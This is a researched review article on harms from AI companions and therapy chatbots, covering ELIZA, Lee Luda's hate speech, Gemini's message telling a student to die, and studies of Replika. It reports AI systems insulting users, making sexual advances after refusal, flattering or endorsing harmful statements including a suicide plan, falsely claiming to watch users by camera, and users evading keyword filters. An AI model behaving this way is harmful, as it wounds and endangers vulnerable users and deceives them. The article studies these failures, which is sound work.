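# AI companions and therapy chatbots: offensive output, familiarity and harm to vulnerable users

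## What changes when a chatbot acts as a friend or therapist

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing friendship, romance or other personal relationship. A therapy chatbot is one that its maker built or markets to treat, prevent or ease a mental health problem. Many people also turn to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT when they are lonely or troubled. In each case the program takes on a social role, such as friend or therapist, that carries expectations about how it treats the user. Many users find comfort in this, but some are hurt when the program says something insulting or wounding, or when it behaves worse as the relationship goes on. The harm can be worst for people who are young or were already ill, impaired or isolated.

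### ELIZA

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the first chatbot to play a therapist, a program Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's own words. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, gave priority to the highest-ranked one, and tried the patterns Weizenbaum had attached to it. For example, one pattern split "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule dropped the first part, kept "hate", and put a stock phrase in front to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The procedure didn't depend on what "hate" means. If a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed an empty remark or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

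ELIZA's patterns were in a separate script, so the program could play other parts and use other languages. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that ELIZA was a platform, and that people remember it too narrowly as a simple mock therapist. Still, the only serious scripts in 1966 imitated Rogerian psychotherapists, who encourage patients to keep talking largely by reflecting their statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role for a practical reason. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. ELIZA could therefore reply without knowing anything about the subject, because the user supplied the understanding it lacked.

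Weizenbaum's best-known observation about ELIZA is that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was a machine, asked him to leave the room after typing a few sentences to it. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) collects his later accounts of this. By 1976 he was writing that brief contact with such a program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story seems weak evidence for that, since wanting privacy is not a delusion and she may not have wanted her employer to read what she typed. The archive also contains differing versions of ELIZA's most famous printed dialogue, which Weizenbaum apparently tidied up before publication. A more modest claim, which later writers named the Eliza effect, is that people easily attribute understanding to a program's replies, even when they know roughly how little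 is behind them.

### Companions, therapy chatbots and assistants

Replika and Character.AI are the standard examples of AI companions. *All too human?* (Shevlin, 2024) uses the term "Social AI" for systems whose primary purpose is to meet social needs, and sorts them by where the personality comes from. Replika's users can shape their companion's character, while other services offer ready-made characters or imitations of real people. Companions are designed for continuity, with a name, often a face, and a personality that persists from day to day. Companion apps commonly earn money from subscriptions, so their makers gain when users keep coming back. In September 2025, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they "monetize user engagement".

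Therapy chatbots such as Woebot are usually narrower than AI companions. Some lead the user through exercises from established talking therapies, and some rely heavily on replies that people wrote in advance. Their makers may sell to employers, insurers or health services as well as to patients, and these organizations have some reason to check whether users get better. In the United States, a company that claims its chatbot treats a disorder has to satisfy the medical regulator, but one that promises only "wellness" can often avoid this, even if its customers have the same problems.

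ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are general-purpose assistants sold for writing, research and code, and emotional support is one of their many uses. Shevlin calls this "indirect" social use and warns that rules aimed at companions may miss it. He also thought ChatGPT poorly suited to a lasting relationship because it could retain so little of a long exchange, but stored memory has since removed much of that obstacle. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports a survey of more than 1,200 psychologists in which 35 percent had patients who used AI as an auxiliary therapist. That is a share of psychologists, not patients, but it suggests that a product's label is a poor guide to how people use it.

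### How a chatbot produces a reply

A modern chatbot runs on a language model, which is a large set of numbers adjusted during training on a huge amount of human writing. *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2025) likens the model's basic operation to auto-completion. Software first cuts the conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens t₁, …, tₙ so far, the model computes a probability P(t | t₁, …, tₙ) for every token t in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end and repeats the step until the reply is complete. After "My dog died this", the model might give "morning" a high probability and "seven" almost none.

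With that training alone, a model continues text in whatever style the text suggests, including offensive styles it learned from the internet. Companies therefore train it further on human ratings. Usually, people compare replies and mark the better one, and the training adjusts the model to make similar replies more likely. This is much of why current assistants are polite. It can also encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests, because people often prefer the reply that pleases them.

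The company then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation that the user normally does not see. The company might instruct the model to answer as a teasing girlfriend, or as a maths tutor who avoids personal topics, so one model can serve both products. Weizenbaum's script served a similar purpose in ELIZA.

A companion chatbot with stored memory saves facts or summaries from earlier chats, and its software adds some of them to the text the model receives next time. The model itself typically doesn't change. If the chatbot seems to know its user better over time, that is mostly because the model receives more text about them. During a long conversation, this text also includes the chatbot's own earlier replies, so a jibe in one reply can lead to more in later ones.

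### Why the role matters

The meaning of an insult depends on who sends it. Suppose a woman types that she has forgotten her mother's birthday again, and the reply is "You're hopeless." This is a joke from an old friend, misconduct from a therapist, and a meaningless glitch from a search tool.

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue that human relationships serve four functions in varying mixtures. Care means helping someone because they need it, without keeping track of what they owe, while transaction means giving in the expectation of a return. Hierarchy lets one person direct another to the benefit of both. Mating covers sexual partnership. A culture expects some of these functions from a given relationship and forbids others, and people judge actions by those expectations. Friends, for example, owe each other care and usually avoid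 tracking favors. A boss gives orders and pays wages, but a sexual comment that might be welcome from a romantic partner is objectionable from a boss.

In one test case, a user tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it cannot discuss the user's personal life and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This seems a sensible limit for a maths tutor, but if the chatbot screens people for mental health problems in a wellness app, the reply seems like a fault and the user has good reason to complain.

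Earp and colleagues argue that users may carry expectations from human relationships over to chatbots. A chatbot probably has no welfare for the user to look after, and it is unclear whether it could ever hold legitimate authority over anyone, but users may believe or pretend otherwise, and their expectations can change accordingly. The evidence is strongest for relationships between people. In a US sample, expectations of this kind predicted moral judgments better than kinship or closeness did. For chatbots, Earp and colleagues mostly offer predictions. They also note that their model describes what people expect, which does not settle what a company ought to build.

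A role can also arise without anyone designing it. Ferrario and colleagues argue that people work out roles turn by turn in conversation. Their example is an entomology teacher and amateur clarinettist who takes over a music history class. Because he is confident and his students feel goodwill towards him, they see him as an expert, though he lacks the knowledge. They call this a social misattribution. An assistant that asks warm, therapist-like questions can lead users to make the same mistake, because it has a therapist's manner without the clinical judgment the role requires.

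Earp and colleagues compare a company providing a chatbot to parents hiring a nanny, whose caring relationship with the child depends on a paid contract. An important difference is that decent parents love the child and will prepare it for the nanny's departure, while a chatbot's provider may have only a commercial interest in the user. The provider also has a reason to keep the user engaged, and it can alter the chatbot or switch it off.

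Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, start from the other end and ask what any relationship between a user and an assistant must avoid. They propose four values as a minimum:

- Benefit. A relationship whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits is suspect.
- Flourishing. The user should have room to grow, which is hard in the company of something that always agrees.
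- Autonomy. Users should act on motives of their own. The threat here is emotional dependence, a reliance on a chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other support or activities, because others can exploit it.
- Care, in the sense of a commitment to meet the other's needs. Software can only simulate concern, so in practice this duty falls on the developer.

A chatbot can meet the expectations of its role and still fall short of these values. A companion that flatters a man every evening may be doing exactly what he wants from a girlfriend app, and he would rate it highly. Manzini and colleagues would still worry, because they see clicks and ratings as a record of what users like in the moment and a remote proxy for the goals users care about more deeply. They have the most difficulty with general-purpose assistants. If a child learning to code with an AI tutor begins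 to confide in it, it is far from clear whether the norms for tutors or for confidants should apply. They concede that their four values come from Western ethics and may not suit other cultures.

### Offence, insensitivity, drift and vulnerability

For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people between July and September 2024, nearly all of them through UserTesting, a platform that pays people for feedback on products. The screening admitted only adults in the United States who had lived experience of mental health problems and had suffered some negative psychological effect from a chatbot. The researchers analysed 290 incidents that participants described and grouped them into 19 kinds of chatbot behaviour, 21 kinds of psychological impact and 15 kinds of personal context. They then presented the scheme to seven members of a mental health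 advisory board in three one-hour workshops.

Everyone in the survey had already had a bad experience, so it cannot show how common such experiences are. Participants' recollections also cannot establish that the chatbot caused the harm. That would take a randomised trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the condition. Chandra and colleagues do provide a catalogue of failures and a rough sense of how serious they were. In about half of the incidents, the effect interfered with the person's daily activities, and in 43 percent the person barely noticed it. ChatGPT accounted for 70 percent of incidents and Character.AI and Replika together for about 8 percent, which probably reflects how many people use each product more than how safe each one is.

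**Offensive output** is output that insults, demeans, harasses or wounds the user or a group of people. Its central class is what Chandra and colleagues call "being disrespectful", which is language that the user perceives as rude, aggressive, argumentative or dismissive. One participant asked about Mormonism, their own religion, and received a condescending answer. That counts as offensive even if a filter for swear words would have passed every sentence. Because the definition depends on the user's perception, it can also cover accurate criticism that the user takes offence at, so it helps to ask whether a decent person in the same role would have put it that way.

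A chatbot can show **insensitivity** without being rude. Chandra and colleagues use "emotional insensitivity" for replies that miss, minimise or ignore what the user is feeling. One participant who wanted advice on asking a roommate to move out got a straightforward answer, with no probing questions and little sign of sympathy. That answer might have been good as a search result, but it would seem cold coming from a friend.

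**Relational drift** is a gradual change, over a conversation or a relationship, in how a chatbot treats its user. For example, a companion might be courteous in the first week but by the sixth greet its user with a mocking nickname he never asked for. This is drift into overfamiliarity, which is intimacy, teasing or bluntness beyond what the user wants or the role permits. If the nickname appeared overnight because the company had updated the model, the user might be just as upset, but the change would be abrupt and the remedy different. One possible cause of gradual change is persona drift, a model's movement away from the character it was trained to show. Experiments are needed to test whether a chatbot's replies become more contemptuous as familiarity grows. The survey is little help, because participants felt the effect immediately in 83 percent of incidents and only after some time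 in 14 percent, and people asked to recall a bad experience presumably think of a sudden one first.

A **vulnerable user** is someone more likely to be harmed by a given output because of age, illness, impairment, isolation or crisis. Chandra and colleagues illustrate this with two fictional characters built from survey answers. John, restless after a quarrel with his sister, gets aggressive advice from a chatbot, dismisses it and trusts the chatbot less. Leah, anxious and alone at midnight after months of struggling with her body image, gets advice that encourages the habits she has been fighting, and it makes her worse. The two receive different advice, so the comparison is imperfect, but John would quite likely have dismissed Leah's advice too. Manzini and colleagues add that vulnerability often depends on context, and mention the recently bereaved. A man with no history of illness can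 be a vulnerable user in the month after his wife's funeral, and his account settings will not show it.

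## Lee Luda: a friend chatbot that insulted minorities

On 23 December 2020 Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, released a chatbot called Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger. It played a 20-year-old university student, and the company wanted it to become "everyone's first-ever AI friend", according to Oh in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*. The Korea Times (2021) reported that more than 750,000 people talked to it in about three weeks, and that over 80 percent of them were teenagers. Scatter Lab withdrew it on 11 January. By then it had insulted lesbians, pregnant women and disabled people, and had given out names, addresses and bank accounts from other people's private messages.

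### Where the replies came from

Scatter Lab already had a large stock of private conversations from its app Science of Love, which estimated, for about $4.50, whether someone was in love with the customer. Customers uploaded their chats from KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging app, and the software measured factors such as how quickly the other person replied and who texted first. Luda's training data therefore consisted largely of conversations between couples or people who hoped to become couples.

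South Korea's privacy regulator later investigated, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises its findings. The company trained Luda on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 users of Science of Love and a sister app, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It also built a database of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had sent. Luda mostly replied by selecting one of these messages, whereas a current chatbot composes its reply a word or so at a time.

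Scatter Lab has not made the messages public, so any account of how a slur reached a user is partly a reconstruction, but it probably went like this:

1. A woman texts her boyfriend. She is affectionate and silly, and now and then she says something about other people that she would never say in front of them.
2. Scatter Lab copies her messages. It removes those that don't suit a female student, such as talk of military service, but a nasty remark about lesbians doesn't clash with the character and can stay in.
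3. From the billions of training messages, the program learns which replies tend to follow which messages. Sympathy often follows "I had an awful day", so a user who types this gets a sympathetic reply.
4. A user asks about lesbians. The best-fitting replies are those that people wrote when lesbians came up in conversation. If a hostile one ranks highest, the user receives it as Luda's opinion.

Oh doubts that couples' chats were full of hatred towards gay people, but even a few hateful messages could have been enough. If one message in 100,000 disparaged a minority, the database would still hold 1,000 such messages, and a question about that minority would bring them up.

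The same process made Luda good company. Luda used slang well and seemed to remember earlier conversations. On Luda's "birthday" in June 2021, five months after the shutdown, its Facebook page received over 30,000 likes and 10,000 comments. One user wrote that Luda "was really my friend". Many people seem to have missed Luda, though Scatter Lab chose which testimonials to print.

### Insults from Luda and abuse by its users

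When users brought up lesbians, Luda answered "I really hate them, they look disgusting", according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021). Guides to turning Luda into a "sex slave" circulated on men's forums, with screenshots as proof. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, responded on 8 January that he had expected users to harass Luda. He said it had blocked certain words and expressions from the start, but that no keyword filter could prevent every inappropriate conversation.

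*Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) draws on 639 screenshots that users posted to a Luda fan forum between 1 and 8 January. About 14 percent showed sexual perversion or harassment by the user, and just under 10 percent contained hate speech or controversial social issues. Friendly and romantic conversations made up 42 percent. People post what is funny or shocking, so these shares are a poor guide to ordinary use. The individual cases are more informative. Some users got sexual replies without typing an explicit word, and the safety system missed these exchanges. In other conversations Luda raised the controversial subject itself, and users who had not been testing it said they were astonished.

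Those cases bear on who was to blame. One news report in the AI Incident Database described users "training" Luda to produce hate speech, as users had done in 2016 with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company shut down within a day. Kim rejected the parallel, saying that Luda did not immediately learn from its conversations. Oh agrees that Luda drew on a fixed database, and points out that the hate speech appeared within days. A user could still steer a conversation towards an ugly reply, but only one that was already in the database. Kim also likened Luda to a young child who had yet to learn what is disrespectful. Oh objects that this comparison spreads the developer's responsibility across everyone who talked to the program. Lee Jae-woong, a former head of the ride-sharing company Socar, wrote in a post preserved in the AI Incident Database that the company was responsible, not the users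 who exploited its chatbot.

### The fine and the relaunch

In April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000, for eight violations of the privacy law, but did not penalize it for Luda's insults. The apps' login terms had mentioned "New Service Development", which the regulator decided was not explicit consent to building a chatbot from people's love messages. Scatter Lab had also posted 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with 22 first names and 34 locations still in them. Oh notes that the other person in each chat had not agreed to anything. A Seoul court ruled on a class action over the data in June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

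A few months before Luda returned in late 2022, Scatter Lab published an ethics checklist written with a government research institute, academics, lawyers and civic groups. It reviewed the first version's failures and set goals for the second. Oh finds that the checklist's remedies were mainly technical, covering data handling and model training, and that it did not reconsider the young-woman persona. It addressed sexual harassment in one vague sentence. The checklist is evidence of what Scatter Lab intended, but Oh's study does not examine the new version's conversations, so it cannot show whether the second Luda behaved better.

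### Three ways to cause harm

Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, separate three problems that a company might otherwise treat as one.

In the **instigator effect**, the chatbot produces the harmful remark itself. Tay is the main example, but the remark doesn't have to be hateful. Another chatbot read out a news story with the line "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which is harmless unless a child is listening.

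The **yea-sayer effect** occurs when a chatbot agrees with something harmful the user has said, or otherwise responds badly to it. When researchers told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women:(". A filter that checks only the chatbot's messages can easily miss this, since "I agree with you!" is harmless on its own. Training on human ratings can make the problem worse by rewarding agreement.

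In the **impostor effect**, the user gets unsafe advice in a situation that calls for an expert. In one experiment, a person on a strong prescription painkiller asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, how much he could drink that night. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock. He concluded that he could drink until then, which the researchers judged could have killed him.

Luda's remark about lesbians is an example of instigation, because the user had asked about the group without insulting it. Its response to sexual abuse is an example of yea-saying. Cho and colleagues observed that Luda often seemed to enjoy the harassment. Some Replika users have complained of the reverse, that their companion harassed them. Evidence of the impostor effect is harder to find. Luda did not pose as a doctor or therapist, but a teenager in trouble may well ask a friend for help, and the old messages between couples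 that Luda drew on are a poor source of advice.

Dinan and colleagues argue that better data and modelling can reduce instigation, but that the other two effects require a system that detects when a situation is dangerous. They cite an experiment in which a chatbot trained on cleaned data produced less offensive output but still responded badly to abuse, sometimes with flirtation and sometimes with aggression.

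### Gemini's message to a student

In 2024 a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework on the problems of ageing adults. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* reports that about 20 questions in, he asked about children whose grandparents raise them. Gemini's reply addressed him as "human", called him "a burden on society" and ended by asking him to die. Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical" responses and that this response broke its policies (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*). It also said the incident appeared to be isolated, in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*.

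Under Dinan and colleagues' scheme, this is instigation, because the student had said nothing hostile for Gemini to agree with. The label explains less than it did for Luda, whose insults had an identifiable source. Writing about ageing often discusses whether old people are a burden, so the homework may have made the model more likely to use that phrase, but this is a guess, and PC Gamer thought the message was unrelated to what came before. "Non-sensical" is also an odd description, because the message's meaning was clear even though it had no bearing on the question.

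The scheme also leaves out who is reading. The student's sister was sitting next to him, and the message badly frightened them both. She told CBS News that the same words could push someone over the edge if they were alone and already considering self-harm. Google said Gemini had filters against disrespectful and dangerous content, but every word in the message is ordinary, and a novelist who had asked for a villain's speech might have been happy with it.

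### Whose standard of offence?

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that whether a remark is appropriate depends on the situation, the culture and the roles of the people involved. On this view, the novelist and the student are a normal case. A man may make a critical joke about his own father, but if his friend replies "yeah your father is the worst", the friend has probably gone too far, even if the joke was just as harsh.

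Their account also helps to explain Luda's overfamiliarity. General social norms determine what is acceptable between strangers, while friends work out their own rules through a shared history, for example by taking turns to pay for dinner. Luda talked to users as if they shared such a history, but it was drawing on the history of other couples. Strangers therefore received remarks that a boyfriend would have let pass, and some of those strangers presumably belonged to the group being insulted.

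Leibo and colleagues conclude that chatbots should not all be held to one standard, because a model that tries to offend nobody ends up sounding like a corporate customer service representative and satisfies no one. They prefer many systems that communities of users can adapt. Someone who opens a comedy-writing app has accepted different norms from someone who opens a tech support app, even if the same model runs both.

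This argument is persuasive for comedy writing but more worrying for companions. A man might sneer at immigrants every evening and give a thumbs-up whenever his companion chatbot joins in. After a month, the jokes would be appropriate by the standards of that relationship, and neither he nor the chatbot would object. Leibo and colleagues accept that behaviour can be appropriate by a society's standards and still be morally bad, as in societies that practised slavery. They would let users customise a chatbot only within limits set by companies, governments and wider norms, but somebody would still have to decide whether the immigrant jokes fall within those limits.

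Strict limits can also make a companion dull, because a user who has burnt dinner for the third time this week may want a friend to laugh at him, not only reassure him. In *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to judge what Luda's users were trying to do. It often mistook ordinary chat for an attempt to test the chatbot, which suggests that cautious safeguards could interfere with natural conversation.

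The joke about the father suggests a partial answer. A user can invite jokes about his own cooking, but he can't consent to jokes about immigrants on their behalf, so a companion could learn how much teasing its user enjoys without learning to imitate his contempt for other people. But a lesbian user may joke about herself and still dislike it when the chatbot joins in, and a man who enjoys being teased may stop enjoying it after he loses his job.

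### What filters can and cannot do

The simplest option is a list of forbidden words, but Luda had one and its users got around it. Adding more words catches more abuse but also blocks innocent conversation. Banning "lesbian", for example, stops Luda from insulting lesbians by name but also prevents a lesbian user from telling it about her girlfriend.

Developers can instead clean the data. This suits a system like Luda, because the company can in principle check every reply before release, though with 100 million replies it would need software to check most of them. For a model that composes its own sentences, cleaning the data reduces unprompted abuse, but users can still get toxic replies with certain prompts. Dinan and colleagues report that developers can also limit toxic replies without changing the original data, by training the model further on a small, carefully chosen set of examples.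 Whoever chooses those examples also decides whose standards of polite behaviour the chatbot learns.

Another method steers the model as it generates text. A second model, trained on toxic language, scores how likely each possible next word is, and the software favours words with low scores. This needs no list of banned words, but it targets toxic wording, so it offers little protection against a polite "I agree" in reply to a harmful statement.

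Dinan and colleagues describe a comparison in which the most successful method used a classifier, a program trained to recognise offensive text. It checks both the user's message and the chatbot's draft, and if either looks offensive, the user gets a stock reply, such as a change of subject. Checking both can help prevent yea-saying, where the chatbot agrees with an offensive message. But these classifiers can be biased too. Some have learned to treat the names of minority groups, or African American English, as signs of toxicity, so the chatbot may change the subject on the people who are most often insulted. A stock reply is also a poor answer to somebody in distress, such as a teenager who repeats what bullies at school called her and may be told to talk about something else because the classifier detected a slur.

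## Replika: abuse and sexual advances from a companion

The American company Luka released Replika in 2017 and markets it as "the AI companion who cares". Users can adjust the looks of their companion's animated avatar. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, put the app's total downloads at 30.7 million and its active users at about 542,000 a month, so most people who try it evidently stop using it. Those who continue can become very attached to it. Some users have also received insults, threats and sexual advances that continued after they said no.

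### Who uses Replika and how it learns

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes typical users as people who want more company than they have. They may have few friends offline, live in a small town, fail to fit in, or be going through something like a death in the family. Basic conversation is free, and a subscription ($19.99 a month at the time) lets users make the companion a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. About half of users have a romantic relationship with their companion.

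The researchers asked 101 users to compare their Replika with other relationships. The users rated it above a close friend on closeness, satisfaction and support, and below only a close family member. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn the permanent loss of various things on a 100-point scale. They gave Replika 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. Both groups came from online forums for Replika users, so the ratings probably describe the more devoted ones. The first group also felt about as close to their colleagues as to the apps and brands they used, which suggests that some of them had little human company.

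Besides storing what each user tells it, Replika lets users give its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) reports that, according to Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, Replika ran as of August 2021 on an in-house version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which Luka had trained further on user feedback. A stored fact affects only one user's companion, but training on feedback changes the model that every companion runs on, so a kind of message that thousands of users liked may reach someone who finds it repellent.

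### Screenshots from 10,149 users

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied posts to the largest Replika forum on Reddit between March 2017 and March 2023. Software extracted 35,390 conversation excerpts from screenshots posted by 10,149 users. Two researchers coded 2,000 of these by hand and identified 13 harmful behaviours, and GPT-4o coded the rest. Altogether, 10,371 excerpts (29.3 percent) contained harmful behaviour. In some of these the user was visibly upset, while in others the researchers judged only that the reply could do harm.

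The 13 behaviours fall into six categories. The shares below are out of 10,314 harmful instances. Zhang and colleagues paraphrased the conversations to protect users' privacy.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Replika grabs the user and kisses them in a role-play. When the user says stop, it asks whether it should. |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | A user says their daughter was bullied, and Replika remarks that it is Monday and time to go back to work. |
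| Misinformation | 18.7% | Replika says the French Open is a golf tournament. |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | A user asks what Replika has learned about them, and it answers "You're a failure." |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Replika invites the user to a date with spaghetti and cannabis. |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Replika says it once sneaked into someone's house and used a hidden camera. |

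Sexual misconduct makes up nearly half of the largest category. Much of the rest is simulated violence or crime, as when Replika proposed robbing a bank "just for fun". Some users presumably enjoyed this, but a sexual advance that continues after the user says no is harder to dismiss as a joke.

Relational transgression is the most original category. The researchers began with existing lists of AI harms, found that these missed much of what they were reading, and took four more behaviours from research on human relationships: disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. In one case of control, Replika told a user to leave work early "because you want to spend more time with me". Another user was deeply hurt when Replika described having sex with others and called it "worth it!". Users can feel betrayed by a companion in a way they wouldn't by a search engine. Disregard alone made up 13.2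 percent of harmful instances, about twice the share of direct verbal abuse (6.4 percent).

Replika's insults could still be vicious. Users received messages saying that they were worthless or couldn't even get a girlfriend. "You're a failure" can sound like an informed opinion, rather than a stranger's crude insult, when it comes from a companion the user has confided in for months.

Zhang and colleagues also classify incidents by who started the harm and how directly Replika took part:

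- As a **perpetrator**, Replika starts the harm and carries it out, for example by insulting a user unprompted.
- As an **instigator**, it introduces something harmful and encourages the user to join in. In one role-play it arrived with beer and cocaine.
- As a **facilitator**, it helps with something the user started. When a user wanted to drink heavily, Replika said it would be a pleasure to help.
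- As an **enabler**, it approves of what the user started or fails to object. A user praised the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, and Replika replied "I love him too". When another user planned to die the next day, it advised them to "do it mindfully".

These terms are easily confused with those of Dinan and colleagues, whose "instigator effect" mostly corresponds to the perpetrator role here and whose "yea-sayer" is close to the enabler. The roles can be hard to assign because an excerpt usually contains only a few messages. If the user had spent the previous half hour steering Replika towards violence, a coder who sees only the last exchange may wrongly conclude that Replika started it.

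The 29.3 percent is also a poor guide to ordinary use. Suppose a companion sends its user 50 messages a day for a year, and the user posts three screenshots, one of which contains the only cruel message. A third of the posted excerpts are harmful, but only about one in 18,000 of the companion's messages was. Some users also provoke Replika deliberately, as in a popular challenge where they gave it virtual guns or knives to see what it would do. Selection can also lower the figure, since someone whom Replika has humiliated may not want to show strangers the conversation.

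The figure may be too high even as a description of the screenshots. The researchers found harm in 454 of the 2,000 excerpts they coded by hand, or 23 percent. The overall total implies that GPT-4o found harm in nearly 30 percent of the others, so it probably labeled replies harmful more readily than the researchers did.

### Advances that users had refused

Namvarpour and colleagues searched reviews of Replika in Google's app store for complaints of sexual harassment. They collected 154,315 English reviews from September 2017 to October 2023, removed very short and very long ones, and kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative. GPT-3.5 marked 1,040 of these as relevant, and human readers confirmed 800, or 2.3 percent of the negative reviews. The count omits any complaints that GPT-3.5 missed. Because users choose whether to write reviews, the percentage doesn't measure how common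 harassment is, but app reviews include a wider range of users than the enthusiasts on Reddit.

In 177 of the 800 reviews, Replika persisted after the user objected. One user said they were in a relationship, and Replika replied that it would tie them up anyway. Another 85 reviews described controls that failed. The advances continued after users downvoted the messages or typed "stop", and Replika flirted with one user who had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent it. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors, including an elementary school pupil who called the flirting "gross".

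Some of these people had come for help. One reviewer had planned to use Replika to talk through their anxiety and wrote that the app had traumatised them. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that people who depend on a companion for support have a reason to put up with its behaviour, much as an employee may tolerate harassment from a boss. Other reviewers feared that Replika was watching them, because it had told them it could see them through their camera. The researchers think it probably made this up, but users had no easy way to know that.

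The researchers propose several causes, including training on user feedback. They cite research suggesting that Replika's main users are young men, a group more inclined to start offensive conversations with chatbots. If most of the people who rate flirtatious messages enjoy them, training on those ratings will encourage the chatbot to flirt, and it can then flirt with a user who wanted a brother. Switching from human-written replies to model-generated ones may also have removed some restraint. Complaints rose after both changes.

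Another possible cause is the photo feature. Around September 2022 Luka began letting avatars send selfies, and complaints surged. At first only female avatars could send erotic selfies. Luka extended this to male avatars in December, when complaints peaked at 2.97 percent of that month's reviews.

Replika also used sex to sell subscriptions. In 93 reviews, users described a romantic or sexual approach followed by a prompt to pay for more. At the seventh message, the companion told one new user that it "missed" them and prompted them to view blurred lingerie pictures.

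The sales explanation seems the strongest, at least for the blurred pictures. A language model may flirt unintentionally, but the subscription offers attached to the pictures must have been added on purpose. The effect of feedback is plausible, but testing it would require Luka's training data. The timing of the photo features is only suggestive.

### Italy's order and the February 2023 update

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors reach sexual content. Luka had 20 days to meet the authority's requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. The company strengthened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, including adults who had paid for it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the removal to outrage over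 unwanted advances, while De Freitas and colleagues attribute it to the Italian order. Both may have contributed, since an order about Italians' data doesn't by itself explain a worldwide change. The authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

Harassment complaints in the app store fell sharply after the update, but the change distressed many other users. Companions that had welcomed their advances now answered "let's change the subject". Users described "heartbreak" and "sexual rejection" on Reddit, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

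De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The researchers found no such shift in the same period of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the season and general complaints about updates are unlikely explanations. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a Harvard Business School working paper in which the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13 percent to 0.65 percent after the update. If those shares refer to the same set of posts, they amount to about four posts before the update and 63 after. Many people also came to the forum to complain, so the mix of people posting probably changed. This is good evidence that the update distressed users, but it doesn't show how many became ill.

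Users grieved even though their companion still had the same name and face. De Freitas and colleagues propose that they felt their original companion had gone. Earlier research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by moral character and personality, and less by memory. Relatives of people with some brain diseases can feel a similar loss. The researchers compare the update to a sudden divorce in which an intimate partner rejects the user completely.

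On 24 March Luka let users return to the earlier version of Replika, with erotic role-play restored, but only if they had joined before 1 February.

Both the sexual advances and the update disregarded what users had chosen. Replika made advances to people who wanted a brother, and after the update it deflected sexual conversation with people who had paid for a lover. A companion that reliably followed its relationship setting would have helped both groups, but it would not have protected a 13-year-old who selected "partner", which was the Italian authority's concern.

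### Companions that mirror their users

A companion can also do harm by going along with its user. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied more than 30,000 chats with Replika, Character.AI, Chai and other companions that people shared on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 for each emotion, and the researchers estimated how much the chatbot's score rose with the score of the user's preceding message. A slope of 0 would mean the chatbot ignored the user's mood, and a slope of 1 would mean it matched every change. The slopes were 0.33 for joy, 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger, so the companions followed their users' moods to some extent, especially the happy ones. They were also less angry than their users on average.

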